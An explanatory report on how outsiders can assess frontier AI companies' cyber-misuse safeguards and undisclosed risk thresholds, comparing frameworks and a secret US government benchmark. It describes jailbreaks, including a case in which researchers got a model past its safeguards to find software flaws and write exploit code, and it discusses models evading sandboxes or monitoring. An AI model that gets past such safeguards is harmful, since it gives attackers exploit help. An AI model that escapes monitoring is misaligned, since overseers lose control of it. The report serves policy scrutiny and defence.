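# How outsiders evaluate frontier model safeguards when risk thresholds are undisclosed

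## Safeguards, risk thresholds and release decisions

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their own servers, and people use them through a chat window, a coding tool or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). The company can therefore check who is sending each request, what they want and what the model is about to answer. A company that releases a model for download gives up most of that control. Misuse safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model.

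Before releasing a model, a company has to decide whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. It usually publishes its decision, but seldom the level of risk it was willing to accept or the measurement that decided the question. Outsiders who want to check the decision have to work out the basis for it themselves.

### A harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not allow.

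OpenAI first adjusts GPT-6 Astra's safeguards according to the user's account. In February it had opened a vetting programme for people who do security work, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model on its abilities, tests and safeguards, describes three settings. Vetted users can get one called Daybreak Blue, which permits more security work. Ordinary users get the default. Accounts that OpenAI already rates as higher-risk get a stricter setting, under which Astra refuses most of the ambiguous requests that the default would allow.

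The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller automated models that sort text into allowed and suspect. At OpenAI, a fast classifier checks only whether the conversation touches cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model identifies the type of threat, if any, and blocks the worst content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its classifiers cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user never typed can trigger them.

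The model may also refuse, because OpenAI has trained it to. With the classifiers switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hostile cyber prompts, so about one in twelve got through this layer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, but OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which tilts the comparison in Astra's favour. If the model begins to write the exploit, a further classifier, which OpenAI reserves for higher-risk uses, detects patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause the answer while it is checked separately.

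Anthropic often sends a blocked request to a weaker model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that triggered the cyber classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, which can't carry out the dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI did the same with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, sending requests to GPT-5.2 instead, according to its *Cyber Safety*. This fallback limits users to the help the weaker model can give, but doesn't cut off help entirely.

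Other safeguards work after a conversation ends or across many conversations. An attacker can split an attack into steps that each look innocent and spread them over several sessions and accounts, which no check on a single message will catch. Monitoring across conversations requires keeping records. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic made 30 days of data retention compulsory for all Fable 5 traffic, overriding contracts that had promised none. Users who keep trying to get around the safeguards may lose access to some capabilities, then be suspended or banned.

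The last layer is repairing safeguards after someone finds a way around them. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the previous safeguards did.

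Anthropic calls this arrangement defence in depth. Its strength depends on how independently the layers fail. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three when their failures are unrelated, but one in ten does when the same trick works on all of them. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

### Jailbreaks, and tests with the safeguards on or off

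A jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests, such as those for one kind of exploit. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a serious attack takes many steps, and the same jailbreak would work for all of them.

Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets through only requests in that margin. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor, saying that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was rating a weakness in its own product, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on the public models.

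Anthropic thinks full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and tries to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Since one may still exist, this result is evidence about how much effort an attacker would need to find it, and only for attackers about as skilled as the testers.

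Pre-mitigation tests measure the model with its safeguards off, while post-mitigation tests measure it as users get it, and the results can differ greatly. On a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks in its default form and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue keeps some safeguards in place, so the 92% is not a true pre-mitigation score, but someone who measured 2.4% from an ordinary account and concluded that Astra cannot write exploits would be wrong. A low score in a capability test may mean only that the model refused to answer, and *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists checking for this as good practice. Some results fall in between, such as the 91.5% refusal rate, which OpenAI measured with refusal training on and classifiers off, so it helps to check which safeguards were active.

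### Three things called "the threshold"

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. It describes the model alone. A safeguard requirement is what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom. A risk threshold is the amount of remaining risk that a developer or government will accept when the model is released, and it applies to the model, its safeguards and its likely users together.

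Sources don't always distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. Meta's safety framework (a developer's published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards) defines its "risk thresholds" by how much a model helps an attacker, which makes them capability thresholds in the sense above. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) treats capability thresholds and red lines as concepts related to risk thresholds, and one of its examples of a model nearing a risk threshold is a Google model nearing a capability level.

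A company that has "published its thresholds" may have published only capability thresholds, without saying how much risk it accepts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies then in print. For the risk that remains, the passages it quotes from Anthropic and OpenAI use the phrases "acceptable levels" and "sufficiently minimized", without giving a number for either.

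OpenAI's decision to release Astra involved a capability threshold, a safeguard requirement and a risk threshold. In tests that OpenAI's experts supervised, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks without human guidance. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its "Critical" capability threshold for cyber. This meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but did not settle whether to release it. Under the safeguard requirement in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. The risk threshold applies to OpenAI's final judgement, made after more work and testing, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI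 then released the model.

To use invented figures, the requirement could have been that a skilled team with $100,000 and three months should fail to defeat the safeguards nine times in ten. The risk threshold could have been a yearly chance below one in a thousand that the model makes a billion-dollar attack possible. An outsider could then test the safeguards against the requirement and argue about whether the threshold is tolerable. Without such figures, the decision depends on the undefined words "robustly" and "sufficiently".

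According to the Frontier Model Forum, some frameworks call for a second assessment of overall risk once safeguards are in place, while others only prescribe a set of safeguards for each capability level. A developer using the second kind can comply without ever stating how much risk remains.

### Why cyber is hard

The same request for a browser exploit could come from a criminal or from an engineer at the browser company who has to prove that a flaw is real before colleagues will fix it, so the wording alone can't show which of them sent it.

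Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers. It prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. Benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches, are meant to pass. Low-risk dual use includes tasks like scanning public systems, and Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction. High-risk dual use includes exploit development, penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weak points) and similar work that security professionals do every day. These requests are harder to judge because their legitimacy depends on who is asking and under what authority. Anthropic blocks the whole category on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

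The safeguards also hinder defenders. In simulated attacks like those security teams run on their own systems, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks in its default form and 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI conceded before launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants. Both companies try to recover some of the defensive value through trusted access, which gives less restricted abilities only to vetted users. Anthropic offers the model underlying Fable 5 to a small group of defenders as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Trusted access creates another risk, because attackers can try to steal a vetted user's account. OpenAI includes such compromised accounts in its threat model.

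A block rate means little by itself, because a classifier that blocked every request would stop every attack but be useless. An evaluator needs to know both how often harmful requests get through and how often legitimate ones are blocked. The line between the two can also change. Anthropic aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so a request considered dangerous this year may become acceptable once competing models can find the same flaws.

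### Four kinds of non-disclosure

"Undisclosed" covers several situations, and they leave an outsider with different things to do.

- Nothing is written down. The developer may have a threshold that it keeps to itself, or none at all, and from outside the two look alike. Three of the policies in METR's survey, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds. Outsiders can press for one, or propose their own.
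- There is a threshold in words, without the test that decides it. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber turns on exploits against "many" hardened systems, with no count or score attached, although the same system card gives indicative cut-off scores for some biology tests. Outsiders can build a test of their own and argue that it fits the words.
- There is a test, but the developer redacts the results. OpenAI's public chapter on Astra's safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that might help attackers. Somebody with the right access could still check the original.
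- The threshold is classified. A government sets the line, or owns the test behind it, and keeps it secret by law. The developer may know where the line is and have no right to repeat it.

One release can combine several of these, as Astra's does with its verbal threshold and its withheld report.

### Who the outsiders are

Most outsiders rely on public documents such as system cards, safety frameworks and company posts. They can use these to check whether a developer's conclusion follows from the evidence it chose to publish.

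Researchers with ordinary accounts can also test the product. They see refusals and, at Anthropic, a notice when a weaker model has taken over, but they must guess at much of what else the system did. Because their probing looks like an attack, they may face the enforcement described earlier. OpenAI warns API users that it may limit access while it reviews suspicious activity, and that it will sometimes flag legitimate research.

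Four private firms contracted by OpenAI tried to jailbreak Astra through a special testing interface that showed them at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. The internal testers may have succeeded because they had better access or more computing power, as one portion of their search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The two groups may also have applied different criteria for success.

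Government institutes test models and can, in principle, handle classified material. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. Its researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but that verdict appears in a post by Anthropic, which makes Fable 5.

Embedded assessors work inside the company, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. They would be best placed to read a document like the full Safeguards Report alongside the tests it draws on, and to ask the people who approved the release how they interpreted "sufficiently".

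## Finding out what a developer has disclosed about its cyber threshold

The first task is to list what the developer has committed to on cyber and what it has left open, which requires only public documents. Evaluators can then use the list to decide which tests are worth running. The task has five steps.

1. Find the version of the safety framework that was in force on the day of release, and save a dated copy. Developers revise these policies, and a threshold from the wrong version proves nothing about the decision.
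2. Copy the cyber capability threshold word for word. System cards and blog posts may paraphrase it, and a paraphrase can be easier or harder to meet than the original.
3. Look for the test that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and for the score that counts as crossing. If the framework has neither, try the system card. Neither document will help if the deciding test is a classified government one.
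4. Look for the safeguard requirement, and for any clause that lets the developer relax it.
5. Record each gap and its kind: no threshold, no test, no score, or a result that the developer has redacted.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, on 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical. The sentence in *Path to Astra* that makes the designation refers to "our Preparedness Framework" without giving a version number. Anyone checking that decision has to find out whether a newer version existed on that date before relying on the April 2025 text.

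The second step is to copy out the two levels. A model reaches High in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI lists two ways to do this: automating whole attacks against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The word "including" comes before both, so a model that removed a bottleneck in some other way might also count.

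There are also two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is being able to use tools to find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention. The second is being able to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

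Both levels depend on the word "hardened", which means made more difficult to attack, for instance by installing every patch, switching off unneeded services or adding monitoring. OpenAI doesn't specify how hardened a target must be. A fully patched server that nobody monitors could count, and so could a bank's network with a security team on duty, but a model that can break into the server may well fail against the bank. Part of the difference between the two levels is that the targets at High need only be "reasonably" hardened.

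"Many" is just as vague. If a model produces working exploits for five of 20 hardened systems, readers could disagree about whether five counts as many, since the model failed on the other 15. It's also unclear whether two versions of the same operating system count once or twice, and whether the model has to produce exploits of "all severity levels" for each system or only across the whole set. Outsiders testing against the Critical level have to settle these questions themselves, and OpenAI can always answer that it meant something else.

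OpenAI's own paraphrases of its thresholds add to the difficulty because they differ from the framework. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, High means developing "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or meaningfully assisting with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The framework's High level doesn't mention zero-days, and both of its examples involve automation, whereas meaningful assistance is enough under the post's definition. A model that helped a skilled intruder a great deal but couldn't run an attack alone might therefore be High by the post but not by the framework. For Critical, *Path to Astra* describes exploits developed "without a person guiding each step". This is less demanding than the framework's "without human intervention", since a person could still guide some of the steps. The framework's wording ought to take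 precedence, but outsiders can't tell which wording staff used when they judged the results.

For the third step, OpenAI explains its method but leaves out the numbers. It runs automated evaluations on every covered model and sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest the model may have crossed a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the level, decide that it hasn't, or order a deeper study, such as an attempt by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. The group also uses "holistic judgment", so an outsider who knew the threshold score still couldn't predict the decision from it. The framework gives no threshold score for cyber, and its only worked example of a test concerns biological weapons.

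Published test results don't make up for an undisclosed threshold. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. But without a figure for where High begins, outsiders couldn't tell how close the models were to it. The scores also can't show whether the practice systems resembled "reasonably hardened targets".

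The fourth step shows that safeguards at High must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. To show this for misuse, OpenAI has to cover every plausible known route to the harm with at least one of three claims: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or the people who have access won't misuse the model.

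OpenAI also sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which is the closest thing in the framework to a measurable requirement. Its appendix suggests what staff might measure, such as how often testers succeed with a given amount of resources, how long a known jailbreak stays open, and how many accounts a tester can create without detection. OpenAI describes the whole appendix as illustrative, and it gives no number for any of these measures. Before this version, OpenAI re-ran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. The new method is probably better, but outsiders have to ask for more numbers.

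The April 2025 text sets no safeguard standard for the Critical level and only commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified one. OpenAI stated its standard for Astra more than sixteen months later, in a separate post, where it said that safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse by malicious actors.

OpenAI may also weaken its safeguard requirement if a competitor releases a system at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. An outsider should therefore check for such an announcement before holding a release to the original standard.

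Some gaps become visible only when two documents are compared. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage from training to release, and says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. The April 2025 framework made that group responsible for assessing the safeguards for a covered deployment. The "may" could be loose wording or a change in procedure, so it belongs on the list of gaps until OpenAI clarifies it.

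### Five developers compared

The table below applies the same steps to five developers. OpenAI's entry comes from the framework just described, and Meta's from version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The thresholds for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are those in force in January 2026, as collected in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The safeguard requirements for those two developers and xAI's entry come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compares twelve developers' policies.

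| Developer and version | Cyber threshold | Test and score | Safeguard requirement | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. Critical: zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | Automated tests with preset indicative scores, followed by judgement. No cyber scores in the framework | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. No standard for Critical | Which targets, how many, what scores |
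| Anthropic, wording of January 2026 | Ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks | None in the threshold | For safety level 3, attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe. None for level 4 | What "significantly" means, and which safety level the cyber threshold triggers |
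| Google DeepMind, wording of January 2026 | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None in the threshold | Measures that it "may include" | What "sufficient" and "severe" mean, and which measures are compulsory |
| Meta, version 2 | Cheaper or easier attacks, automated zero-day exploitation, or scaled fraud, with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | No fixed set of tests | Reduce the risk to that of a model that could not "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario | What "substantially" and "significant" mean |
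| xAI, August 2025 | A level of harm: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, including from attacks on critical infrastructure | xAI removed the capability thresholds that its draft contained | Measures such as refusals and output monitoring, without the capability levels at which they apply | What a model must be able to do before the measures apply |

The Anthropic entry can't be used to judge releases after February 2026, when the company issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Fable 5 came out that June, so a critic who judged its release by the January wording would be using the wrong document. The January wording gave useful examples of the ability in question, such as discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. The critic would need to check whether version 3 keeps this wording, whether it adds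 a cyber test and a score, and whether it requires particular safeguards for a model that crosses the threshold.

A developer can change a threshold substantially when it rewrites its framework, as Meta did. In January 2026, Meta's first cyber outcome was an automated break-in to a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Version 2 requires only that the target have security "typical for that class of environment", which a model could defeat sooner. But version 2 also adds a condition that the attack lead to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. A model could meet either version without meeting the other, so it's hard to call the change a tightening or a loosening.

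Version 2 is more precise about zero-days. Meta is concerned with flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find, if a model can find and exploit them for "significantly less" cost or time. Outsiders could choose test targets that meet the one-month threshold by asking experienced teams for estimates, but they would still have to guess what saving counts as significant.

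Meta's safeguard requirement is somewhat circular. A model needs extra safeguards if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and the safeguards suffice when the model no longer could, but Meta doesn't define "substantially". Meta withholds the full steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. It promises to publish a preparedness report with each major release, containing enough evidence to justify its rating of the remaining risk, and to give reasons for redactions where it can. Outsiders therefore have to continue the third and fourth steps in that report.

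OpenAI's definition of the harm it is concerned about starts at hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and xAI's starts at $1 billion. Neither company states how likely such harm would have to be before it refused to release a model. A risk threshold needs that probability as well as a description of the harm.

xAI once had more to check. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds and that xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. The month before, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. The order of events doesn't show why xAI removed them. But an outsider with only the final version would never know that a line had existed, or that a model had crossed it, which is a good reason to save dated copies.

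### What the companies agree on

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 paper draws on discussions among experts at its member companies, which then included all the developers in the table except xAI. The members agree that further analysis or stronger safeguards are warranted when a model significantly helps people with little cyber expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or when a system can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker, and several mention well-protected targets.

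The members' thresholds agree less than they seem to. The paper sets out the thresholds of six members, and only Amazon's and Microsoft's mention the attacker's level of skill. Amazon's is the most specific, and concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work. OpenAI's High level doesn't mention novices, so a model that turned beginners into competent attackers might cross Microsoft's threshold while leaving room to dispute whether it had crossed OpenAI's. The Forum also found that frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the most harm.

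According to the Forum, cyber thresholds are hard to set partly because defenders patch old flaws while researchers find new ones, and an ability that looks advanced this year may later be routine defensive practice. The same ability also helps both attackers and defenders, so its existence alone doesn't show which side gains more. Risk thresholds would address this directly because they concern expected harm, but the Forum considers them difficult to implement reliably when nobody can estimate future risks with much confidence. Most developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are easier to measure, and accept that they are only a proxy for risk.

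Members' wording is also imprecise. They describe the help a model gives as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that developers must then judge for themselves how much help is acceptable. It also finds little consensus on what counts as a security "best practice", so that term has the same problem as "hardened".

The Forum's members think that no single test is likely to show that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and it remains unclear which combination of tests would. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model is told what to look for, which a real attacker wouldn't know, and published solutions may have been in its training data. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, are more realistic but may have no defenders. Developers also give their models different tools for these tests, so scores from different companies are hard to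 compare.

The Forum suggests checking whether a model does certain tasks significantly better than other available resources. The tasks are planning an attack, finding a new zero-day exploit, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. An outsider could use this list when a framework names no test, and could compare the model with a search engine or an older model on most of the tasks. However, the Forum's suggestion leaves "significantly" and "hardened" undefined.

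The Forum represents the companies whose thresholds it describes, so it has some interest in presenting vagueness as unavoidable. Most of the difficulties still look real. They are good reasons to expect that a threshold will be wrong at first and need revision, but weaker reasons for not disclosing a working threshold that already exists, and OpenAI does set indicative scores before testing.

### Ratings of the frameworks

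Ratings are a quicker way to see what a framework lacks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

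Each framework received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion. Zero means no mention, 25% a partial treatment with few details, 50% a moderate one with important gaps, and 100% an exemplary one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores and the passages behind them, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

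Scores were low, with a median of 18% across all twelve developers. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Of the other three developers compared above, Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A developer that copied the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers call their standard aspirational, so 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what is feasible. The comparison with 54% is more informative, because at least one of the twelve had already written down each practice behind that score.

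Developers received some of their lowest scores on the criteria closest to the question of thresholds. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and none expressed that as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10% on setting measurable safeguard requirements. Stelling and colleagues looked for requirements such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% and found none. OpenAI scored 75% on describing its safeguard requirements in words, because it separates resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring and vetted access. An outsider can therefore use the best available framework on this point to decide which questions to ask about the safeguards, but not to determine whether any of them is good enough.

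The scores are a limited basis for judging a release because they cover only what developers wrote in their frameworks. A company with strong internal practice scores badly if its document is thin, and a company can score well while ignoring its own promises. As an example of the second case, the study cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share its evaluation results. The scores also reflect whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is, so a developer could set a clear threshold far too high and still earn the points. Each score applies to a whole framework, so none rates a cyber threshold in particular.

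Some of the scores are also out of date, because the researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the earlier version of Meta's, and both companies have since replaced them. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI developer that came third with 24%.

Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but other ratings put Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also rated Google DeepMind higher in its AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas. Both of these ratings cover things outside the frameworks, such as safety research. Stelling and colleagues looked only at written commitments, where Meta's were more explicit and Google DeepMind's left more to the company's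 discretion. Their rating is more useful for finding out what a developer has promised about cyber, and the quotations they published are more useful for this than the total scores.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early 2026, a watchdog complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The dispute is probably about safeguards against misalignment, which protect against harm that a model causes without a malicious user directing it. The relevant text is one row of a table in the framework, and it can be read in two ways.

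The row's last column lists what OpenAI requires at the High cyber level. One item is misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. On a plain reading, any model at High needs them once OpenAI's staff use it widely.

The column before it describes the risks that these safeguards address. One is that a model gets past OpenAI's own sandboxes or monitoring, and OpenAI does add a condition to this risk, saying that it arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". A model has that capability if it can, without a human directing it, carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. On this narrower reading, a High model that lacks long-range autonomy doesn't pose the risk, so it doesn't need the safeguards.

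The plain reading fits the text better. OpenAI put the condition in the description of the risk, not in the requirement, and it could have written an exemption if it had wanted one. But the narrower reading has some support elsewhere in the framework. OpenAI chooses safeguards by first identifying plausible ways for the harm to happen, and there may be none for a model that can't act alone for long. The framework's appendix also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can satisfy the misalignment requirement.

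That appendix narrows the practical difference between the two readings. Under either one, OpenAI would need evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy before it could do without the other safeguards. An outsider can look for a published evaluation of that capability, or for the misalignment safeguards report that the framework mentions in connection with it. Even a published evaluation might not be conclusive, because OpenAI classes long-range autonomy as a research category, a group that includes capabilities it can't yet measure rigorously.

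The requirement applies to models that reach High. OpenAI had been planning since December 2025 as though every new model could reach that level, but that isn't the same as deciding that a particular model had. The misalignment item covers internal use, not the kind of release the complaint is about. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale", so outsiders can't tell how many of its engineers would have to use a coding model before the requirement took effect.

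The wording may expose OpenAI to a fine. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI could remove the main ambiguity by adding a clause to the requirement specifying whether it applies to High models that lack long-range autonomy.

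## When a government keeps the threshold secret

In June 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to set a cyber threshold for AI models and to classify the test behind it. The threshold is secret, so outsiders have no wording to interpret, as they would with even a vague company threshold. The government has also withheld the procedure for reviewing models that cross the threshold.

### Executive Order 14409

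Trump signed the order on 2 June, and its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. On a narrow reading, the director only sets the threshold. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm reads the clause more broadly, as giving the director final authority over which models meet the threshold.

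The agencies must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building counts as covered. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. This access comes before the release to these partners, so the public may have to wait more than 30 days. According to the law firm, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

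A final clause rules out using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline to hand over a covered model and release it anyway, unless the government has some other power to stop it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5, so developers have reason to doubt that they could refuse without consequences. The law firm expects participation to be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

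Designation isn't even formally voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order's text mostly supports his complaint. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the order provides no appeal and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. But the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a developer that didn't take part might avoid designation at least until release.

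The NSA's threshold is a capability threshold. The order sets no risk threshold or safeguard requirement, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe to release when the 30 days end. Someone with clearance to read the benchmark would learn how capable a model must be before the government wants to examine it, but not how well its safeguards must work, unless the unpublished framework covers this.

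### The framework and the lawsuit

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials discussed it with selected companies the next day. Another official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

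Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the text, collected these reports in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The framework reportedly covers only closed-source models with advanced abilities that might threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, officials from several parts of the administration would examine the model in a high-security environment, with all access logged and the company's own employees restricted. None of these second-hand accounts gives a test or a score.

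On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

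Protect Democracy had already sued four federal bodies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It argues mainly that the public needs the records urgently, partly because new models are already going through the review. It also distinguishes the benchmark from the framework. Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking process, and nothing in it suggests that the 30-day access period or the choice of trusted partners would also be secret. Protect Democracy asked for the records, or a justification for withholding them, by 30 September. It narrowed its request later in September.

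On 30 October, the government refused to release records on its AI pre-release review framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal on 2 November and noted that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of withheld records. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said they could not release any part of them.

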